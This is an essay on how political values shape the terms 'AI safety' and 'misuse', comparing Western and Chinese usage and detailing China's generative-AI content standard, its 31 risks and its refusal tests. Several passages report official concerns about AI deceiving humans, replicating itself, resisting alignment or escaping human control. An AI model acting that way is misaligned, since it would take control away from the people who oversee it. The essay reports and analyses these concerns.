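# Contested Political Values in the Terms "AI Safety" and "Misuse"

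## How can a word like "safety" carry political values?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Misuse means using such a system for a purpose that some authority has prohibited, such as writing malicious code. Both terms appear in national laws, AI companies' rules for users and international agreements. Governments in Washington, Beijing and Brussels all say they want safe AI and no misuse, but they often mean different things by these terms. One country's rules can treat a chatbot's joke about a head of state as ordinary political speech while another's treat it as harmful content, and officials in both countries can correctly call their rules safety rules.

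A word like "safety" can carry political values because it means very little until someone decides what needs protecting and from what, and those decisions are often political. Moral philosophers, scholars of international relations and engineers who write product standards have each explained part of how this happens, mostly without considering AI.

### Safety, security, accident and misuse

English has two words, "safety" and "security", where Chinese has one, *anquan*. Safety is protection from harm in general, but in practice mostly from accidents. Security is protection from intentional harm, such as theft, sabotage or attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so as a safety measure Alice adds a checksum, a number she calculates from the message, and Bob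 repeats the calculation to check that it matches. The checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new one for the altered version. To protect against her, Alice needs a security measure, such as a code that depends on a secret key.

People who work on AI do not keep to this distinction. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the broad reading. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives its three headings as malicious use, where someone sets out to cause harm with AI; malfunctions, where the system fails; and systemic risks,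 the wider social harms from widespread deployment. Only malfunctions would count as safety in the narrow engineering sense.

Misuse fits poorly under either safety, understood as preventing accidents, or security. Suppose a user asks a chatbot in plain words for something it can produce, and it produces it. This is no accident, because nothing malfunctioned and the user got what they intended. Lin and colleagues classify deliberate misuse under security, but they define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's own data, algorithms or operations, and the user attacked none of these. The episode counts as misuse because somebody with authority had ruled out the user's purpose.

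How broadly to define "AI safety" is a choice, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) openly treats it as one. The paper uses conceptual engineering, which asks what concept it would be best to have rather than how people already use the term. Some researchers reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. The paper argues for the broadest option, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as catastrophe. This definition has much in its favor, since a person wronged by a biased system has suffered a real harm. But it depends almost entirely on what counts as harm, and governments disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about safety.

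### Four blanks, and a fifth for misuse

The most useful definition of safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards for products. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Society's values therefore help determine what counts as safe, even in a technical definition.

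A claim of the form "X is safe" is incomplete, then, until someone has filled four blanks.

A safety rule can carry political values first through its choice of what to protect. ISO/IEC count only harm to people's health, property and the environment. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions", and institutions include courts, stock exchanges and ruling parties. Nothing suggests that Lin and colleagues had ruling parties in mind, but a government that wanted to protect its ruling party could adopt their definition unchanged.

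The second blank is the danger the rule protects against. A bank's customers may need protection from fraudsters, or from the bank. The third is how much risk people will accept. The answer cannot be zero, because every product carries some risk, and a chatbot that refused every request with any conceivable bad use would be useless. The fourth is who judges. In product standards, the judge may be the committee that drafts the standard or the manufacturer that applies it. For AI, the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* proposes common definitions but leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Leaving that blank empty is a sensible way to get many countries to use one vocabulary.

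Scholars of international relations ask almost the same questions about the word "security". *Securitisation Theory*, E-International Relations' introduction for students, asks whom the security is for, what it is from, and who provides it, and the engineers also ask how much.

"Misuse" has all four blanks and a fifth, because a thing can be used wrongly only if someone has defined its right use. In ISO/IEC's guide, the supplier defines it. Foreseeable misuse is use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that predictable human behaviour can bring about, and the users the guide covers include children and elderly people. The term implies no blame there, and a designer who expects people to stand on a chair should build it to take their weight. In discussions of AI, the word has come to imply blame, and the supplier is no longer the only one defining right use. The company that trained the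 model may have a list of permitted uses, the firm that built a service on top of it may have a shorter list, and the state may have a third, so the same request can be proper use on one list and misuse on another.

### A leaflet calling a strike

In an invented example, a warehouse worker asks a chatbot to help write a leaflet urging colleagues to stop work on Monday until the company restores their overtime pay. The chatbot corrects the grammar and suggests a stronger headline. Was its help safe? Here are two ways to fill in the blanks.

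| | Product safety | Public order |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule protects | Health, property, the environment | Social stability and the political order |
| From what | Injury or damage | Collective action outside official channels |
| How much risk is acceptable | About as much as with a word processor | Very little, because a small stoppage can spread |
| Who judges | The supplier, working to a published standard | The authority responsible for public order |
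| Who authorised the proper use | The supplier, for writing in general | The state, as a condition of offering the service |
| Verdict on the leaflet | Harmless | Unsafe, and misuse |

The two judges can agree on all the facts, including what the text says and how many workers are likely to walk out. More testing of the chatbot would not bring them together, because they differ over what the test is supposed to detect. A score such as "harmless in 98 per cent of cases" also depends on what counts as harm. A model that writes the leaflet passes under the first definition and fails under the second.

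The right-hand column is sometimes a pretext, but a government that fears strikes is not wrong about what they can do. In August 1980 a strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, which began over the dismissal of a crane operator, grew into Solidarity, the trade union movement that helped end Communist rule in Poland nine years later. Democracies worry about some strikes too, and many of them forbid soldiers or police officers to stop work. The fear of disorder, which also runs through Chinese rules on generated content, can be sincere and even well founded. The difference between the two columns is political. It depends on whether one thinks the existing political order deserves protection from peaceful pressure by its own citizens.

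The worker's employer could fill the blanks in yet another way. If the warehouse company had bought the chatbot to plan delivery routes, it would count the leaflet as misuse even if everyone agreed that the leaflet hurt nobody.

### Three ideas about such words

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams used the term "thick concepts" for concepts that describe and evaluate at once, such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Whether such a word applies depends on the facts, so a person can get it wrong, and if it does apply, that usually gives someone a reason to act. Williams argued that there may be no neutral description that picks out the same cases, contrary to an older theory that any such word can be split into a neutral description and a mark of approval or disapproval. To predict how people will apply the word to a new case, an observer has to understand what they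 care about, though he need not care about it himself. "Harmful content" works the same way. A list of banned phrases will not let an outsider predict what a moderator in another country will remove next week, but understanding what that moderator is there to protect might.

A second idea comes from *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956), which discusses words whose use people endlessly dispute. People can settle whether a picture is painted in oils because they agree on what "painted in oils" means, but they can't settle whether it is a work of art in the same way. Gallie set conditions for such a term. People must use it to praise an achievement, and that achievement must have several parts that they can rank differently and be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others use the word differently, and must defend its own use against theirs. One of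 Gallie's examples was democracy. He noted that some governments insist they are democratic while denying citizens free elections on the Western pattern, and he thought Westerners were confused when they treated the power to vote a government out as the absolute requirement for democracy. "Safety" meets most of Gallie's conditions fairly well.

"AI safety" may fail a further condition. Gallie required all sides to look back to a shared example whose authority they accept, as rival Christian churches do. He used this condition to distinguish a contested concept from a muddle in which one word covers two different things. A shared example is hard to name for AI safety. Aviation might serve for accidents, but it offers no guidance on leaflets. If there is no shared example, the two columns of the table may hold two concepts that share a word, and a better vocabulary would clear up much of the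 confusion without resolving the conflict of interests.

The third idea is securitisation, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe in *Security* (1998) as presenting an issue as a threat to survival and thereby lifting it out of normal politics. Security talk, in the book's words, "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, 2011). Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) had already compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where speaking the words performs the act. By saying it, a state's representative claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. In the warehouse example, a leaflet about overtime would normally be a matter for bargaining and labour law. The theory predicts that calling it a threat to stability changes the procedure, and may justify deleting the text and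 finding out who asked for it.

Buzan and his co-authors held that such a claim securitises an issue only when an audience accepts it, and critics have complained ever since that they never made clear who the audience is. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, cites the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, for which Tony Blair won the formal agreement of Parliament without the moral support of the public. Acceptance is even harder to identify where the legislature seldom refuses the government and the press cannot object. The theory also leaves aside whether the threat is real, so showing that someone has made a securitising move does not show whether they were right to make it. A government can securitise a danger that exists, and a warning about AI-designed pathogens is as much a securitising move as a warning about strikes.

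### If every word carries values, does anything follow?

An obvious objection is that "healthy" and "clean" carry values too, as does "slippery" when a standards committee has to decide how slippery a floor covering can be. If even that decision depends on society's current values, then it is unsurprising that "AI safety" carries values, and this gives nobody a reason to treat one government's use of the term differently from another's.

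Judgments about safety rest on values, but that doesn't make them all politically contested, because some values are more widely shared than others. One way to check how widely a value is shared is to see whether the verdict changes with the judge. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, a Chinese regulator, an American company's safety team and an official in Brussels would probably all call an answer unsafe. Their verdict rests on the value that people should not die in a pandemic, which nearly everyone holds. If someone asks for an essay arguing that the government bungled its response to a flood, the verdict depends on the judge, because regimes disagree about whether criticism of the government is a harm at all.

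The shared values are less specific than they look. Williams allowed that some ethical beliefs are "universally held and usually vague", such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill someone, but he thought they fell far short of a system. Agreement that pandemics are terrible fills the first two blanks but not the others, which are how much legitimate virology a chatbot should refuse for the sake of caution and whether a foreign inspector may check that it does. Some cases also mix the two sorts of value. During an epidemic, a post claiming that the health ministry is hiding deaths may get people killed if it is false and save lives if it is true, and the ministry is a poor judge of which it is.

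It therefore makes more sense to classify specific safety requirements as neutral or political than to classify the word "safety" itself. ISO/IEC advise their drafters to avoid "safe" wherever possible and name the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". The same substitution works for AI. Governments with very different politics could probably all accept the rule "Chatbots must not give instructions for making a virus more contagious", but several of them would reject "Chatbots must not help workers to organise strikes". They could all sign "chatbots must be safe" without settling whether it forbids helping workers to organise strikes.

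## What does the Chinese word anquan cover, and how much does translation explain?

In Chinese, "chatbots must be safe" and "chatbots must be secure" can be the same sentence, because *anquan* (安全) means both. This ambiguity explains some of the disagreement between Beijing and Western capitals over AI, but even perfect translation would resolve surprisingly little of it. Because one word covers crashes, hackers and threats to the government, officials may conflate them, or foreigners may misread officials who don't.

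### One word, many compounds

Chinese speakers rarely find *anquan* ambiguous, because the words around it settle the meaning. A seat belt is an *anquan* belt, and the UN Security Council is the *Anquan* Council. The compounds can be quite exact. *Shipin anquan* (food safety) means that food is safe to eat, while *liangshi anquan* (food security, literally "grain *anquan*") means that the country has enough to eat. Specialists who need a sharper distinction use separate terms. In its Chinese documents, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses *he anquan* for protecting people from nuclear accidents and *he anbao* for protecting nuclear material from theft.

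*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) pointed out that English is unusual in having two everyday words, "safety" and "security." German uses *Sicherheit* in the words for both seat belt (*Sicherheitsgurt*) and Security Council (*Sicherheitsrat*). Russian *bezopasnost* also covers both meanings. It is the B in FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and it appears on factory posters about hard hats.

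*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and in "AI *anquan*" the neighbouring word doesn't show which is meant, as it does with seat belts. An AI system can fail, attackers can break into it, and a user can use it to harm someone else. In *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that the Chinese government published in Chinese and English, one Chinese heading uses *anquan* once to cover networks, data and AI. The English heading is "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". The English version also uses both "safety" and "security" for nuclear and biological *anquan*.

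Elsewhere the official translators had to choose between "safety" and "security". The preface describes an approach "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security", where the Chinese uses *anquan* both times. China Daily (2025), a state-run newspaper, used "the people's security" when it reported the same passage. The official wording suggests fire brigades and clean water, while China Daily's suggests something closer to police work. Someone reading only the English text would not know that a translator had made this choice.

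### Two English titles for one standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, for chatbots and other services that generate content. *Anquan* appears twice in its Chinese title. The first use, in *wangluo anquan*, is easily translated as "cybersecurity". The second describes what AI services must achieve, and the drafters' English title translates this as "basic security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, chose "basic safety requirements" for its May 2026 version. It explained in a note that it thought the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

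The drafters wrote the standard primarily for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but an English reader would not guess this from either translation of anquan. "Security" suggests a document about intruders who steal model files or plant backdoors, while "safety" suggests one about the model's own failings and, to readers who follow debates about AI, possibly catastrophe. CSET (2025) traced this family of standards to the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

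Both titles are defensible. "Security" fits because the drafters worked for the national committee on cybersecurity and require companies to audit code and look for backdoors. CSET itself writes "security" in those passages. CSET's reasoning also works well when a chatbot produces forbidden content by accident. It works less well when a user deliberately asks for a pamphlet against one-party rule. The standard requires services to refuse questions that plainly try to draw out illegal content. The pamphlet request is not an accident, but it is hardly an attack on the system either. A reader cannot learn from either English word what these passages protect.

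### The doctrine behind the word

*Anquan* gets its political reach from a doctrine that Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, set out on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of a new national security commission. English writers often call it the comprehensive national security concept, though official translators now prefer "holistic approach to national security". Xi wanted the state to treat very different threats as one connected problem, under the Party's central direction. In 2014 he named eleven kinds of security, from political to nuclear.

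The doctrine became law a year later in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which the regime, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustained development and other major state interests are free from danger and threat. Article 3 ranks the parts, with the people's security as the purpose, political security as the foundation and economic security as the basis. The articles that follow set out the state's tasks, which begin with Party leadership and include borders, banks, food, culture, religion, nuclear power and the polar regions. AI is not among them, but Article 34 allows the state to keep adjusting these tasks as the country develops.

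AI then entered official plans in stages. In July 2024 the Party resolved to create a system for supervising AI safety, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. In early 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that AI safety appeared in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies. By May 2025 the white paper's list of security domains had grown to twenty, with AI and data at the end, and the government wrote that the list would keep changing. In a separate chapter on the state of the world, it warned that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology bring unpredictable risks to national security and social stability worldwide.

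Joining that list matters because political security ranks above the other domains. The government defines it as the security of state power and the political system, which in China means above all the Communist Party's hold on government and the socialist system. It calls political security the "lifeline" of national security. Officials are to plan security in every other domain with political security in mind, and to stop nonpolitical risks from becoming political. For the warehouse worker's leaflet about overtime, this goes further than a ban on sedition would. A pay dispute is not political, but an official who follows the doctrine has to consider whether it could become political and whether a chatbot would speed that up.

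The government defends this ranking by arguing that without political security, China would fall apart and nobody could protect the people's interests. Chinese readers have reason to find this plausible, since the century before 1949 brought foreign invasion, warlords and civil war. A state that cannot keep order would also struggle to enforce safety rules, such as those for factories. The white paper cites ordinary safety too, including a rate of 0.44 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024.

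This is a good argument for having a functioning state but a much weaker one for keeping a particular party in charge, because countries whose governing parties lose elections generally keep their police, courts and food inspectors. The white paper connects party and state by declaring that the Party, the people and the country are "an inseparable whole". Anyone who accepts this can treat a threat to the Party as a threat to the people without further evidence, but a skeptic would ask how it applies when some of the people are complaining about the Party.

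The doctrine also fits poorly with securitisation theory, which holds that calling something a security matter lifts it out of normal politics. With twenty domains and a standing commission, security in China is a large part of normal politics. The government denies overdoing this and says it seeks neither "over-securitization nor absolute security". The law gives the denial some support, but whether an English reader sees it depends on the translation. In the Hong Kong government's English text of Article 2, the state's interests need only be "relatively free from danger", much as ISO/IEC standards allow a tolerable level of risk. The version on the website of DigiChina, a Stanford project, omits "relatively".

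### Testing the translation theory

The single word does affect how officials and scientists sort risks. TC260, the cybersecurity committee behind GB/T 45654-2025, had earlier issued the broader *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Under the single heading of AI safety risks, it lists both generated content that threatens "ideological security" and the danger that AI will copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Many English-speaking researchers would put these in different documents, if they included ideological security at all. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a test suite from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence similarly has a "safety and values" category that covers both slander of the Communist Party and help with cyberattacks.

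This breadth probably helps Chinese scientists who worry about loss of control. They don't have to argue for a new category, because *anquan* is already an official priority and plainly includes their subject. The breadth also makes it hard to tell from a budget or a law for "AI *anquan*" how much of it will go to their work and how much to filtering speech.

The word also causes confusion in bilingual documents. Party texts call for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, finds that this phrase has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. The 2015 law fits his reading, since the article that calls for core network technology to be secure and controllable ends with China's sovereignty in cyberspace. An AI researcher in London who reads "safe, reliable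 and controllable" will understand the English correctly but think instead of whether people can switch the machine off.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes an "imagined convergence" of this kind. Its example is an AI safety pledge that leading Chinese companies published in both languages in December 2024. It also urges caution about a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, that China cares about the same safety risks. The warning is fair, but the convergence is partly real. The original Chinese of TC260's passage about machines seizing control from humans describes the same fear that Western researchers have.

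The word helps explain why unlike things share a heading and why foreigners can miss this, but it explains much less about why political control is under that heading. Even a perfect translation would include "political security" and "ideological security", as the English text does now. It would also include the article of the 2015 law that makes upholding Party leadership a task of national security, and the one that puts spreading "unlawful or harmful information" beside hacking as an offence against network security. Translators have varied a good deal over the clause that ranks political security. The white paper's official English has the approach "grounded in" it, China Daily makes it "the fundamental task", and the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* has "its root". All three versions make clear that political security is fundamental.

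Taiwan offers a better test than any translation, because people there use the same word, written with the same two characters. Taiwan's voters removed the governing party in 2000, 2008 and 2016, and no doctrine there makes one party's rule the foundation of security. Germans have used the similarly broad word *Sicherheit* under several very different constitutions. If a broad word pushed governments towards broad controls, Taiwan and Germany ought to resemble the People's Republic more than they do.

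Having separate words for "safety" and "security" does not bring agreement either. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy objected that a body concerned only with deliberate harm would neglect systems that fail on their own. It compared this to ignoring an airplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. Translation does not explain this dispute, since everyone in it spoke English and knew what both words meant.

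In *guojia anquan*, the Chinese phrase translated as "national security", *guojia* may be more misleading than *anquan*, because it can mean nation, country or state. The website of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an American government body, carries the 2015 National Security Law as the *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China*. The articles are the same under either title, but to many English readers "state security" suggests secret police, while "national security" suggests something every government has.

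Governments can also avoid the word *anquan*. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on "AI-related risks and benefits", with a separate channel for "AI-related incidents", as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese wording in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) matches this, with *fengxian* for risks and *huiyi* for benefits. These words translate without much loss, but they don't settle the political question of what counts as a risk or an incident. If a chatbot helps a few thousand people organise a protest outside a ministry, an official in Beijing may well call that an incident, and better translation alone would not bring his American counterpart to agree.

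## What does Chinese regulation count as an AI safety risk?

A Chinese national standard lists 31 risks to check for when assessing whether a chatbot is safe. Many of them, such as sexist content, leaked trade secrets and bad medical advice, would be familiar to a consumer protection office in any country. The first group on the list covers subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image. The standard has no entry for biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, although other Chinese documents treat both as serious dangers. How similar Chinese and Western concerns appear therefore depends a good deal on which documents one reads.

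### From the Interim Measures to a checklist

The list goes back to July 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold core socialist values. The Party officially lists twelve such values, including prosperity, patriotism, democracy and freedom. Article 4 names forbidden content, beginning with incitement to subvert state power, but doesn't explain how a chatbot should uphold a value such as prosperity. It also requires measures against discrimination, respect for intellectual property and other people's rights, and steps to make output more accurate and reliable.

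The Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. This covers almost any general chatbot. The duty depends on the service's influence over the public, not on the model's capabilities. The Measures would not apply to a laboratory that built a model that designs pathogens but kept it in-house, though other laws might.

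TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what the assessment involved. It listed 31 risks in five groups, based on the five clauses of Article 4. It also required the company's legal representative and others in positions of responsibility to sign the report. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, which lists the same 31 risks and took effect on 1 November 2025.

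The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, so it is not binding by itself, but companies treat it as compulsory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety research group, says that companies have to submit their keyword lists and test questions when they file. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft, reports that companies run all the required tests themselves and that almost none hires an outside tester. The authorities then run their own tests before a model's release, and provincial offices of the CAC often expect better scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommends writing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, while the standard requires 2,000.

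### The 31 risks

The standard also requires that those 2,000 questions include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
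| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Health, reputation, likeness, privacy | 140 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 40 |

The smallest permitted question bank has 2,000 questions. The minimum for core socialist values is 400, a fifth of that bank. Together, the minimums add up to 1,130, so a company with the smallest bank can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes.

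Political risks make up a smaller share than the first group's name suggests. Discrimination gets more guaranteed questions than the core-values group, which itself includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, all of which most governments restrict in some form. Three of the core-values group's eight risks plainly concern protecting the state: inciting subversion of state power and overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or "undermining national unity and social stability". Two others have no clear limits. "False and harmful information" depends on who decides what is false, and the other covers anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

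Other parts of the procedure focus even more on politics. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The library is only required to cover the first two groups of risks, with at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Bit Wise concluded from details like these that political censorship is the standard's bottom line.

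The scope of "social stability" depends on who writes the questions. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined a set of sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped to write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as a way of undermining national unity. The standard's wording allows this broad reading but doesn't require it. Under such a reading, the warehouse worker's leaflet could fail on social stability even if it didn't mention the government.

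By contrast, a request for help in making a virus more contagious has no separate entry. A tester would have to put it under terrorism or under danger to other people's health, and the health category requires only 20 questions in total.

### What a pass mark means

The checks begin before training. A company takes a random sample from each proposed data source, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the data again and applies the same limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means material containing any of the first 29 risks, which include harm to the national image but not inaccuracy. A foreign newspaper could therefore be rejected as a source if more than one in twenty of its sampled articles contained such material. The company must also filter the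 data it collects, and at least 96 per cent of a hand-checked sample of at least 4,000 items must pass.

Testers then assess the model itself by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This single pass mark covers very different failures. If a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 140 about other people's rights, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 70 of them. If it made no other mistakes, the chatbot could fail every one of these, including those on defamation, privacy and health, and still pass with 93 per cent. On the same condition, it could fail half of about 200 core-values questions and pass.

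A company that relied on this arithmetic would risk failing the regulators' own tests. It would also have to pass a separate refusal test, which covers only core values and discrimination.

Enforcement of the data rules is less certain. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for more freedom over training data and suggested that regulators control outputs instead. An anonymous technology worker cited by Bit Wise argued that companies may conceal data that breaks the rules.

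Much of the standard would cause little argument abroad, such as its rules protecting users, including from the company providing the service. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and if the opt-out is in a menu, it should take no more than four clicks to reach. Guardians must be able to limit children's time on the service. Companies must get separate consent from each person whose sensitive personal information they use.

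### Questions a chatbot must answer

The refusal test uses two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that a chatbot should refuse and one of questions that it must not refuse. The second bank has at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics. Nine concern China, including its political system, history, ethnic groups, national image and "heroic martyrs", people whom the state honours for dying in its service. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of those from the second.

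The second bank partly protects users. The standard requires an answer unless a question is "obviously extreme" or plainly meant to draw out forbidden content. Without that requirement, a company afraid of the regulator would find it safest to block every question containing the word "Party", and pupils could not ask how the National People's Congress works.

Yet the duty to answer probably shapes what people read more than the duty to refuse does. Someone who is refused an answer about an event knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. But when the chatbot must answer, the test of generated content requires the answer to be free of the 31 risks.

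A user might ask a chatbot, "Why does the same party always govern China?" The question is about the political system, so refusing to answer could count against the company. Calling the arrangement unjust could count as harming the national image, and recommending competitive elections might look like a challenge to the socialist system. Explaining the official reasons is safe. A chatbot also has to discuss heroic martyrs, and it must do so respectfully because Chinese law makes it a crime to insult them.

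To meet both requirements, a company has to train its model to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, not just filter keywords. According to Concordia AI, a companion standard on data annotation, the labelling of examples for training, requires at least 200 examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. TC260 stated this aim openly in 2024, when it told companies to test users' input so as to guide models towards "positive" content. The 2025 rules on model output omit that phrase, but the two banks still give companies reason to guide models this way.

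The standard does not supply sample answers, so a company has some freedom in how its chatbot responds. It could have the chatbot describe a controversy in neutral terms and hope the regulator's testers consider the reply neutral. Experiments on the chatbots are needed to show how Chinese companies use that freedom.

### The case for stability

Chinese officials have a serious argument for including social stability among safety risks. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. According to the essay, the United States and Europe start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries treat individual rights and the public interest as inseparable. On this view, states have a right to choose rules that suit their own conditions, and nobody should impose a single regulatory model on all of them.

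In economists' terms, the argument is that stability is a public good, meaning that everyone in a place benefits from it whether or not they pay for it. If chatbots repeat a false report that a bank is failing, people who have never used a chatbot may lose their savings in the resulting run. The user wanted the answer and the company was willing to give it, but most of the harm falls on other people. A safety rule that considered only the user would miss this harm. The essay says that forged audio of political leaders crossed borders in 2026 and that criminals used open-source tools to stir up public opinion in several countries, so the fear isn't confined to China.

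This is a strong case for some rules on generated content, but a weaker one for the standard's first group as written, because harm to the national image is different from harm to the public. A bank run hurts depositors, while an accurate report of corruption hurts officials and may help everyone else. Information about danger is also a public good. In 2008, infant formula contaminated with melamine made about 300,000 Chinese babies ill. Officials in Shijiazhuang had held back the manufacturer's report for more than a month, around the time of the Beijing Olympics, which may have kept things calm for a while but was bad for food safety.

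The essay also claims more agreement among developing countries than there is. Opposition parties in India, Brazil and South Africa regularly defend the right to embarrass the government, and they aren't simply borrowing the idea from Europe.

### Where the catastrophic risks went

The 2024 version of the requirements mentioned the dangers that most alarm many Western researchers. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The drafters left this passage out of both the May 2024 draft of the national standard and the final version.

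This is weak evidence that China cares only about censorship. The passage had little force to begin with, since it set no test or pass mark and matched none of the standard's 31 risks. The standard also exists mainly to support the filing of public chatbots, for which content is the obvious concern. Chinese officials could address the larger dangers in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

The framework's second version came out in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as an instruction manual and the first version as more of a declaration. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its application, and indirect effects on society. Its examples include AI that becomes self-aware and knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons. Its countermeasures include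 kill switches and ways to return to an earlier version of a model. China's national computer emergency response centre, which organised the work on the framework, also helped draft the standard.

The framework is technical guidance with no legal force, while failing to meet the content standard can keep a chatbot off the market. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a similar imbalance in institutions. China had set up a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, staffed partly by people who seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe, but it mainly represented China abroad and imposed no binding frontier rules at home. Some of its member bodies tested models for both kinds of risk, checking whether the models harmed the national image and whether they could advise users on making dangerous chemicals.

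Since then the balance has begun to change, largely because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Concordia AI's 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China finds that concern has moved from what systems can say to what they can do, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report in which a major standards body listed 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that a report from CAICT, a state think tank, names "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk.

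Papers and proposals show what experts are thinking about, but company practice has changed less. Thorbecke reports from the same study that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the previous year. A concern with what AI systems do can also still be political. An official who feared strikes would be more alarmed by an agent that sent the warehouse worker's leaflet to 300 colleagues than by one that only corrected its grammar.

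The strongest official language came in the *Qiushi* essay. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. The same paragraph mentions doctored historical footage and AI attacks on water and power systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called the essay the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Because trust between governments is low, Qing Yuan recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

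### Is China converging with the West?

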